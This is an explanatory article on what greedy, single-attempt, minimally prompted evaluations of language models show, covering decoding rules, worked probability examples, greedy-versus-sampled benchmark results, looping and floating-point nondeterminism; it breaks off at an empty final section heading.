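# What Single-Attempt Greedy Evaluations of Language Models Do and Do Not Show

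## Greedy, single-attempt, minimally prompted evaluation and why it is used

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and researchers usually test one by giving it a fixed set of questions and counting the right answers. The score depends on both the model and how the tester runs it. A model that can try each problem ten times, use a calculator, or find out that its first answer was wrong will often score higher than the same model answering once with no help. Many published scores come from the simplest setup, in which the tester asks each question once, in a short prompt, with no tools or feedback, and the software always picks the continuation that the model rates most probable at each step. We call this a *minimal run*.

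A minimal run takes little compute and is simple to describe. It is harder to tell how well the resulting score reflects what the model can do or what its users will get, and the answer depends on how models produce text.

### From probabilities to text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

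$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the tester sets. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own distribution. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit, as the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explain.

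The rule for picking the token is the decoding rule. Take the text "The capital of Australia is" and suppose, to keep the sums short, that the vocabulary holds only three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The chance that each token comes next then depends on the rule:

| Decoding rule | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
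| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| Top-p sampling with p = 0.7 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Setting the temperature to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three values become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives the second row. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Canberra and Sydney together reach 80%, above the 70% threshold, so the group excludes Melbourne.

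Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. The Columbia notes recommend trying it first because it avoids improbable text and takes no more compute than sampling, with one run of the model per token. Testers usually ask for it by setting the temperature $T$ to zero. The sampling formula would then divide by zero, but the top token's probability approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero, so software treats the setting as an instruction to decode greedily. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points out that temperature zero fixes the sampling rule but not the arithmetic, so the same prompt may not produce the same text each time.

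### The settings of an evaluation

A benchmark is a collection of questions with a way of marking the answers. An attempt is one complete answer that the model gives from a fresh start. A scorer marks the attempt, for example by comparing it with a stored answer, running a program against tests, or asking another model to judge. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the best automatic tools for telling whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. This is why multiple-choice questions and answers that must match a string exactly are popular. On multiple-choice questions, the software often generates no free text and instead compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D.

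A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples before the question. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, often because the prompt asks for it. A reasoning mode is a setting in which a model writes long reasoning without being asked, because it was trained to. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call on, such as a search engine or a machine that runs code. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. Feedback is information about results that the model receives during the task, such as an error message. Correctness feedback tells the model whether its submitted answer was right. The token budget caps how much text the model may read and write on one task.

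Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models*, lay out evaluation as a chain of such decisions, running from the choice of benchmark through the prompt and decoding settings to the script that picks the answer out of the model's text. For the purpose of reading a score, seven of them matter most:

| Choice | In a minimal run | Some alternatives |
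|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Greedy | Sampling at some temperature, top-p sampling |
| Attempts per question | One | Five, ten, hundreds |
| Prompt | The question and a short instruction | Solved examples, advice on method |
| Reasoning | No request for it | Chain-of-thought prompt, reasoning mode |
| Tools | None | Code execution, web search, files |
| Feedback | None | Test results, permission to retry |
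| Token budget | Room for one answer | Enough for hours of work |

The definition does not specify whether the model's reasoning mode is on. If it is, the model will write pages of working before its answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Two minimally prompted runs can therefore differ considerably in how much reasoning precedes the answer.

The choices are otherwise independent, and testers combine them freely. *ToolFailBench* (2026), which tests how models fail when they use tools, uses greedy decoding on all 1,000 tasks by setting the temperature to zero. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists the number of repeats and the use of tools separately for each test. Some of its tests run once and others five times.

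*Your First Task*, a tutorial for lm-evaluation-harness, the free test software that Biderman and colleagues maintain, sets up a benchmark of school mathematics problems with a minimal prompt. The prompt contains only the word "Question", the problem, and the word "Answer". Sampling is off, and generation stops at the first blank line, even if the model is still in the middle of its working. An answer counts as correct only if it is an exact match.

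### Where the practice came from

Biderman and colleagues trace much current practice to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which described its testing procedure thoroughly but came without code. GPT-3 had no special training in following instructions, and OpenAI typically showed it a few solved examples first. Asking questions without examples became the natural choice only after developers trained models to follow instructions, which is the reason Artificial Analysis gives for leaving examples out.

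Test software then made this setup easy to adopt by default. According to the *Task Configuration Reference* for lm-evaluation-harness, a new benchmark uses no solved examples and runs each question once unless someone changes the settings. A copy of the source code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, shows that the program also switches sampling off when a text-generation task has no generation settings of its own. The default for such a task is therefore greedy, single-attempt, zero-shot testing. Benchmarks that come with the package have their own settings, which can include examples, but researchers often leave the other settings unchanged. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), a paper on more efficient evaluation, is typical. It uses the software because it is widely adopted, and keeps the default parameters except for the number of examples.

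The maintainers also say that they choose defaults by following whatever the companies that train models agree on, ahead of what evaluators prefer. These companies are hard to influence, and many do not release their models in the form they tested, so anyone who wants a comparable number has to imitate their procedure. This partly explains why conventions persist.

Code-writing benchmarks also encouraged single-attempt greedy evaluation. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from 2021, counts a program as correct if it passes a set of tests, and reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. When k is 1, one program per problem is enough to compute a score, and the greedy one is the obvious choice. Papers now use "pass@1" for both a single greedy attempt and an average over several sampled ones, so readers have to check which one a paper means.

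### The case for it

Testers most often cite reproducibility as their reason for using greedy decoding. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Configuration Parameters*, a guide to the company's test software, recommends temperature zero for this purpose. Greedy decoding also makes it easier to tell what caused a change in a model's answers. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) tested whether altering a model's internal activity while it answered questions about different cultures improved its answers. Sampling would have added random variation, so a gain might have been luck. Using greedy decoding both with and without the alteration made it possible to attribute a change in the answers to the alteration. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to differences between models. It tested 31 models with greedy decoding and identical prompt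 templates, so that a better prompt for one model could not be mistaken for a better model.

The most complete recent example is *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026), which gave 19 models 83 competitive programming problems and accepted one program for each. The prompt told the model that it was an expert competitive programmer, stated the problem with its time and memory limits, and asked for a correct solution. The models had no tools and no second tries. The researchers preferred greedy decoding because they accessed the models through many providers and wanted comparable results. They were mainly interested in comparing this condition with one in which the prompt also contained an expert's written plan. Adding the plan raised the average share of problems solved from 23.2% to 37.7%. Each condition had 1,577 attempts and the rest of the setup was unchanged,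 so it is hard to attribute the rise to anything but the plan.

The same study is weaker as a ranking of models, and Hadhoud and colleagues warn against treating it as a definitive one. Running every model under the same settings proved difficult. The Gemini 2.5 and GPT-OSS models ran at temperature zero, but GPT-5, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the Claude and DeepSeek models ran on their providers' default settings. GPT-5 reasoned at high effort and o3 at medium, which may explain part of the gap between their scores of 67.5% and 51.8%.

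Greedy decoding is even harder to use with newer models. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests with a temperature of zero. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) rescanned ten models to check whether their measurements would repeat, and nine offered no temperature control. Artificial Analysis now uses temperature zero only for models that do not reason before answering, and 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, leaves each model at its provider's default temperature. The plain prompt is most of what these testers still share with the minimal run.

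Cost is a more durable argument for single attempts, and it applies under any decoding rule. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed and energy use of programs that 13 models wrote for 109 problems in seven programming languages. One program per model, problem and language made 9,919 programs to generate and check, and ten attempts each would have made nearly 100,000. Biderman and colleagues add that large test suites are hardest to afford for independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible because they have no model to sell.

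Attempts also add up during training, when model developers save copies of the model at intervals and test each one. Testing 50 copies on 1,000 questions takes 50,000 attempts at one per question and 800,000 at sixteen. A rough score is enough for a developer watching for a drop in performance, provided that the error stays the same from copy to copy. It does not always stay the same. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy and sampled scores were within 1.7 points of each other for one model but 12 to 18 points apart for another, which repeated itself endlessly when decoded greedily.

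Single-attempt evaluation also suits uses in which only the first answer counts. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), MedAgentBench, a test of models that carry out clinical tasks, scores one attempt at temperature zero because a single wrong action can have serious consequences. The same applies, with lower stakes, to competitions with strict answer formats. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Basem and Christlein, 2026) describes an entry to a contest in which systems answer exam questions from images. The entry used greedy decoding, a short prompt and a 192-token limit on answers, because a model that read the image correctly could still lose credit for adding an explanation. It came first in the short-answer part, although it combined the answers of several models.

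This last argument is a good reason to score the first answer, but it supports greedy decoding only where the product also decodes greedily. A chat assistant running at its provider's default temperature may give two users different first answers to the same question. A greedy run would record only one answer, possibly one that neither user saw.

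## How greedy decoding chooses an answer

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. The resulting answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long, can differ from the most probable complete text and from the answer that the model gives most often when sampled. Whether the greedy answer is correct is also only weak evidence of how often sampled attempts at the same question would be correct.

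### A question that greedy decoding gets wrong

The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step, given the tokens already chosen, and never changes an earlier choice. A first token that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives can therefore commit it to a text whose later tokens all have low probabilities.

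Suppose that the correct answer to a maths question is 12, and that the model can begin its working in three ways. It gives a probability of 40% to token A, 35% to B and 25% to C. Its chance of finishing correctly is 10% after A, 90% after B and 80% after C. To keep the sums short, treat everything after the first token as a single step. The table gives one possible set of probabilities for the complete texts:

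| First token | Ends in 12 | Ends in 15 | Ends in 18 | Ends in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | 4% | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| B (35%) | 31.5% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| C (25%) | 20% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Total | 55.5% | 17.5% | 17% | 10% |

After A, for example, the model ends in 15 with a probability of 35%, and 0.40 × 0.35 gives 14%.

Greedy decoding picks A and then the most probable ending after A, which is 15. The resulting text has a probability of 14%, while the text that starts with B and ends in 12 has a probability of 31.5%. Greedy decoding therefore gets the question wrong, although 55.5% of sampled attempts would end in the correct answer, 12, and only 17.5% would end in 15.

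A better search for the most probable text would not remove the problem, because that text can end in an answer that is not the most probable one. Beam search, for example, keeps several partial texts and extends each of them, so it can recover from a poor first token. But suppose the model has a 90% chance of giving the wrong answer 15 after A. The text from A to 15 then has a probability of 36%, which makes it the most probable text, and greedy decoding finds it. The answer 12 still appears in 55.5% of samples because three different texts lead to it and their probabilities add up.

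The most probable text can also be unlike what the model normally writes. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, but its chance is about 1 in 38,000, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. Similarly, text generated by choosing the most probable token at every step tends to be flat and repetitive. This matters more for an essay than for a maths problem, because thousands of different wordings of a solution can end in the same number.

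### A good average from two bad verdicts

Now take a second question with the same first-token probabilities but different chances of a correct finish: 90% after A, and 10% after B or C. The sampled accuracy on each question is the sum, over the first tokens, of the chance of picking the token times the chance of then finishing correctly:

$$\text{Question 1: } 0.40 \times 0.1 + 0.35 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.555$$

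$$\text{Question 2: } 0.40 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

| | Greedy score | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0% | 55.5% |
| Question 2 | 100% | 42% |
| Average | 50% | 48.75% |

The averages nearly agree, but the greedy result is misleading on both questions. It counts one question as failed even though the model gets it right more often than not, and the other as solved even though the model usually gets it wrong. Sorting the questions by difficulty using the greedy results would put them in the wrong order.

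The averages agree here only because the two errors cancel. On a benchmark with three questions like the first and one like the second, the greedy score would be 25% and the sampled accuracy about 52%. The decoding rule does not guarantee that the errors cancel, so the size and direction of the gap must be measured.

### Greedy and sampled scores on real benchmarks

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling on six benchmarks in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and six smaller models with downloadable weights, all from 2023 and 2024. They ran each model once with greedy decoding and then, depending on the benchmark, 16 to 128 times with sampling at temperature 1 and no top-p cut-off. The table compares the greedy score with the average score of the sampled runs.

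| Benchmark | Task | Sampled runs | Greedy minus sampled, in points | Models for which greedy was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short programs | 128 | +5.5 to +26.7 | 7 of 7 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 128 | +0.7 to +11.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult requests, many about code | 16 | −0.1 to +7.6 | 6 of 7 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice exam questions | 32 | −2.9 to +2.7 | 6 of 7 |
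| MixEval | Questions with short answers | 16 | −0.2 to +2.1 | 5 of 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Simpler open-ended requests | 16 | −2.4 to +2.4 | 1 of 7 |

Greedy decoding did best on code. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, solved 58.5% of the HumanEval problems with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% with sampling. The two methods gave similar scores where the possible answers were few or short. On AlpacaEval 2, in which another model judges the responses, sampling scored higher for every model but one. Song and colleagues suggest this is because AlpacaEval's requests are easier and half of them are for information, but say they do not know why greedy decoding usually scores higher on other benchmarks.

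Part of the reason may be that a single bad token can easily spoil an answer. In Aboulalaâ's example, 3% of the probability at each step lies on implausible tokens, so a sampled text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. One wrong token can break a program but often leaves a conversational reply usable. Song and colleagues also found that raising the temperature to 1.5 badly hurt Llama-3-8B on maths and code but did much less harm on open-ended requests, which fits this explanation.

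If this is right, the sampling settings in the experiment were unusually harsh, because at temperature 1 with no cut-off, the model can still sample every implausible token. Many products use a lower temperature or top-p sampling, which make such tokens rarer, so the gap between a greedy score and what users get is probably smaller than in the table. The gap may also be smaller for stronger models. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the seven overall, had the smallest gap on both HumanEval and GSM8K.

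The decoding rule also changed how the models ranked on GSM8K, where three of the 21 pairs swapped places. Yi-1.5-34B beat GPT-4-Turbo by 85.4% to 84.5% with greedy decoding but lost by 81.7% to 83.8% with sampling. Qwen2-7B, a small Alibaba model, led Yi-1.5-6B by nine percentage points with greedy decoding but trailed it by about one with sampling.

One GSM8K problem is a real counterpart to Question 2. Manny has paid $60 for a course of ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the cost is more than $10 per class he attends. How many classes can he miss? At $10 each, $60 pays for six classes, so he can miss four. Qwen2-7B answered "4" with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. Song and colleagues present this as an example of greedy decoding outperforming sampling.

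The working in the greedy answer doesn't suggest that the model understood the problem. The model divides $60 by ten to get a price of $6 per class, subtracts 6 from 10, and calls the result a number of classes. The answer is correct by coincidence, but a scorer that checks only the final number would give it full marks. The sampled results are a better guide to whether the model understood the problem.

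### Correct answers off the greedy path

Greedy decoding can also miss correct answers that the model gives often, as in Question 1. Results from two older techniques show that this happens in practice.

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples several chains of thought for each question and takes the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that it gave large gains on maths benchmarks over a single greedy chain of thought. Correct chains can reach the same answer by different routes, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers.

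In Question 1, 12 wins an outright majority of five sampled answers about 60% of the time. With a hundred samples, it is almost certain to get the most votes, because the next most likely answer has a probability of only 17.5%. In Question 2, the correct answer has a probability of 42%. It wins a large vote if the remaining 58% is split among answers that each have less than 42%, but loses if one wrong answer has all 58%. A majority-vote score can therefore be well above or below sampled accuracy.

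Voting works only when a program can check whether two answers are the same. It suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than essays or computer programs. It also takes many attempts per question, so its results measure what the model and the voting procedure can do together.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) asked a model questions without requesting any reasoning, took several of the most probable first tokens, and continued greedily from each one. The ordinary greedy path often went straight to a wrong answer, while some of the other paths led to step-by-step working and a correct answer. The model's confidence in its final answer also tended to be higher when it had written out the working. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, uses this confidence to choose among the paths.

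That experiment is directly relevant to minimal runs of the period, because a model given a bare prompt and decoded greedily could fail a question even though a different first token would have led it to the solution. The result is less relevant to a model in a reasoning mode, which writes out its working anyway. Such a model may still have many correct answers off its greedy path, and pass@k, which a later section covers, is one way to count them.

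### When greedy decoding gets stuck

A model in a reasoning mode may write thousands of tokens before answering, and it can start repeating a passage and never stop. Greedy decoding makes this more likely. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model often assigns the highest probability to another repetition, and a greedy run stays in the loop for as long as that remains true. Sampling can leave the loop at any step by picking a less probable token. If each repetition gives a 5% chance of leaving, a sampled run has about a 95% chance of escaping within 60 repetitions.

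*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several reasoning models with downloadable weights on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. All of them looped at low temperatures. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems.

The clearest evidence about the cause came from distilled models, which learn by imitating text from a stronger "teacher". OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its teacher barely looped, so greedy decoding alone cannot explain the loops. The study traces them to small errors in what the student model learned. These errors are similar from one step to the next, so they push the model the same way each time, and greedy decoding amplifies them. The study reproduced this mechanism in an artificial task of finding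 a path through a network, and found similar patterns in the text of real reasoning models.

A model stuck in a loop usually continues until it reaches its token limit, often without giving an answer. If none of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping responses contained an answer, its greedy score could not exceed 70%, however good the model was at mathematics.

Several developers now advise against greedy decoding for this reason. In the documentation for Qwen3, a 2025 family of models, Alibaba tells users in capital letters not to use greedy decoding in reasoning mode, because it can cause worse performance and "endless repetitions". It recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95, and sampling from only the 20 most probable tokens. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly on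 complex maths and reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek had already changed its testing for the same reason. For its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, it sampled several answers per question at a temperature of 0.6 and reported their average accuracy. It had found that greedy decoding led to more repetition and made scores vary widely between saved versions of the model.

A developer's advice on settings can be inconsistent. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a Hugging Face user called PhilippeEiffel pointed out a conflict between two parts of the documentation for the newer Qwen3.6. For reasoning tasks with the reasoning mode off, the recommended temperature is 1 in both parts, but the draw is limited to the top 20 tokens in one and the top 40 in the other. Testers who use "the recommended settings" should therefore record the values they used.

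For a model with such a warning, a low greedy score is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge or skill being tested. To check whether greedy decoding lowered the score, a tester can count the responses that hit the token limit and read a few of them.

### The dispute over deterministic testing

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader case against testing with one fixed answer. It argues that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that reducing it to a single answer per prompt hides the properties that matter most and underestimates both what models can do and how easily they fail. It also reports that some abilities appear sharply as models get larger under sampling but nearly vanish under greedy decoding, and that dangerous responses can be too rare to appear in a single run.

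The two worked questions support the core of this argument. A tester cannot tell a success rate of 42% from one of 99% by looking at a single answer. But some of the evidence concerns other settings. Joshi and colleagues show that models which look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often fail when the prompt is reworded or reordered. A tester using greedy decoding could also find these failures by rewording the prompts. They also find that majority voting works much worse without randomness, which is nearly true by definition because all the votes are then the same.

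Whether deterministic tests underestimate a model's ability, as has been claimed, depends on what the reader wants to know. Song and colleagues found that greedy answers scored higher than the average sampled answer on most benchmarks. A greedy score can still be too low as a measure of what the model could do with several attempts, or when the model gets stuck in a loop.

Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are valuable for finding bugs, checking that an update has not broken anything, and some scientific audits. For most other purposes, they ask only that the frequencies of different outcomes stay stable across sets of runs.

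Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, give a reason for keeping greedy scores. They trained small Qwen models on worked solutions with a penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The penalty encouraged the models to concentrate on fewer tokens. The table shows accuracy without the penalty and with the best strength of penalty for each measure:

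| Benchmark | Greedy | Sampled at temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 49.1% → 58.2% | 38.3% → 57.3% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 52.7% → 57.1% | 42.2% → 52.4% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 42.0% → 47.2% | 37.0% → 46.8% |

The gains were about twice as large under sampling as under greedy decoding. Dhanakshirur and colleagues expected this, because their method is meant to lower the probability of wrong answers, and a greedy run mostly doesn't reflect the probability of outputs it didn't produce. They state that a greedy score is not an estimate of sampled accuracy, and that two models with very different sampled error rates can give identical greedy answers.

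They nonetheless put the greedy results in the main part of the paper. A model can score better under sampling simply because its probabilities have become sharper. Suppose that training multiplies every logit $z_i$ by a number $c$ greater than 1. Sampling at temperature $T$ then gives

$$\frac{e^{c z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c z_j/T}} = \frac{e^{z_i/(T/c)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(T/c)}}$$

which is exactly what the original model would give at the lower temperature $T/c$. If $c$ is 2, sampling the new model at 0.8 is the same as sampling the old one at 0.4. The temperature setting has not changed, but the effective temperature has halved.

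In the worked questions, doubling the logits for the first token changes its probabilities from 40%, 35% and 25% to 46.4%, 35.5% and 18.1%. If the chance of a correct finish after each first token stays the same, sampled accuracy rises from 42% to 47.1% on Question 2 and falls from 55.5% to 51.1% on Question 1. These changes don't reflect any learning about either question. The greedy answers stay the same, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which token has the highest probability.

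This makes greedy decoding a useful control when comparing two versions of one model. Uniform sharpening cannot produce the greedy gains of four to nine points in the table, so the training must have changed some of the models' top choices, which the sampled results alone could not have shown. Sampling at several temperatures would be another check, but Dhanakshirur and colleagues sampled only at 0.8. If the old model at a lower temperature matched the new one, sharpening would be enough to explain the gain.

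Changes in effective temperature do not affect a greedy score, but the score may still be a poor forecast of what users will get. This advantage also matters only in comparisons where sharpening could plausibly explain the difference. Dhanakshirur and colleagues add that anyone who needed a single answer from one of their models would decode greedily, because greedy accuracy was higher at every setting. Their own results include one exception, on MATH, where sampling scored 46.75% and greedy decoding 46.67%, a negligible difference. The advice is sound for these small models but does not carry over to reasoning models that loop.

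*CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that turns a 3D shape into an editable design program, one operation at a time. Its main results use greedy decoding because the rival systems also produced one answer per shape. The paper also reports tests of sampling on two versions of the model, one trained only on examples and one trained further by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the target shape.

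Sampling did at least as well on every measure. On a set of real mechanical parts, the overlap between the model's shape and the target rose from 75.2% to 82.8% for the first version and from 88.3% to 89.5% for the second, which had further training. The share of unusable programs from the first version fell from 12% to 0.4%. The second version stayed ahead on all three sets of shapes.

Kabisov and colleagues call sampling the better decoding rule, but they changed more than the decoding rule. At each step they drew 12 candidate operations, ran them all, and kept the one whose result was closest to the target. This is a legitimate way to use the system, since the target shape is its input. But the gain reflects the combined effect of random sampling, selection, and twelve times as many program runs per step. To test sampling alone, they would have had to draw just one random operation at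 each step, and that might well have done worse than greedy decoding.

The two versions kept their order, but this is also only modest evidence that rankings stay the same when the decoding rule changes. One version was a further-trained copy of the other, and its initial lead of 13 points shrank to about 7 under sampling with selection. Qwen2-7B's nine-point lead on GSM8K disappeared when Song and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to sampling.

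## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Models often give different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding, even though it has no random step. The differences begin with rounding in the computer's arithmetic and can grow into different reasoning and a different final answer.

### From a rounding error to a different text

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The exact answer is 1.0043, but BF16 gives two different results:

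| Order | First addition | Second addition |
|---|---|---|
| Small numbers first | 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043 | 1 + 0.0043 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 |
| Starting with 1 | 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1 | 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 |

In the second order, rounding removes both small numbers because each is less than half the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers. FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, gives the same result in both orders.

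A model computes many sums to produce a single token, some with thousands of terms. GPUs, the chips that run most models, contain many small processors called cores that work in parallel. The order of addition depends on how the software divides the sums among the cores. That division varies with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts and add the partial results at the end.

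A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, identified this as the main reason outputs vary at temperature zero. The post disputes a common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that the order of addition varies by chance with the timing of the cores. Thinking Machines repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The company also says that generating text normally involves no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but a user cannot control other people's requests.

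Other experiments fit this account. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that TinyLlama, a small model, repeated its greedy answers exactly when it ran again in the same number format. Only 41% of the answers stayed the same after a switch from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues do not contradict the account, because they compared different setups and did not run the same setup twice.

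Most rounding differences are harmless, because the top token is well ahead of the second. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show the probabilities at the point where two greedy answers to the same question split:

| | "know" | "have" |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 49.75% | 43.91% |
| Second answer | 46.64% | 46.65% |

A lead of nearly six percentage points may look too large for a rounding error to remove. But under the softmax formula, at a temperature of 1, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

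$$z_{\text{know}} - z_{\text{have}} = \ln\frac{49.75}{43.91} \approx 0.125$$

Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, rounding the top logit down to the next number would erase its lead.

Once one token has changed, the model computes every later token from a different text, so the answers can become more different as they get longer. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, further differences had produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

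### How much the scores change

Both birthplaces are correct, so a scorer would probably accept either. To see how often a split changes the score, Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of maths and programming problems. They used greedy decoding in 12 setups, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows how widely the 12 scores spread, as a standard deviation in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and MATH500 has 500. The first two models are reasoning models.

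| Model | AIME 2024: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest of these figures as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. If 12 scores have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 17 points, or at least six problems on a 30-problem test. Two researchers could run the same model greedily on the same test, with different hardware, and reach quite different conclusions about the model.

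But the small size of the test also accounts for much of the figure. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the same model's scores on MATH500 had a standard deviation of only about one point. The experiment included no large models, so it doesn't show how much their scores would vary.

Reasoning models were more affected because they write much longer texts, which gives near-ties more chances to occur, and because, as Yuan and colleagues found, these models' two most probable tokens often had very similar probabilities. In BF16, the AIME answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first differed after an average of 46 tokens, compared with 430 in FP16. The length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens between BF16 setups, compared with about 200 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of that difference comes from the length limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning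 models and 2,048 for the others. Looping may also contribute, since a response that loops in only one setup will be far longer there.

Different texts often lead to the same score. In BF16, 99.6% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 differed in at least one setup, yet its score hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave different texts for 73% of the AIME problems in FP16 and still got the same score in all 12 setups. The texts may differ only in wording, such as "that" in place of "the". When final answers do change, a gain on one problem can cancel a loss on another. A researcher who needs a stable average may be able to ignore differences that would matter to someone studying individual answers.

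### Models behind an API

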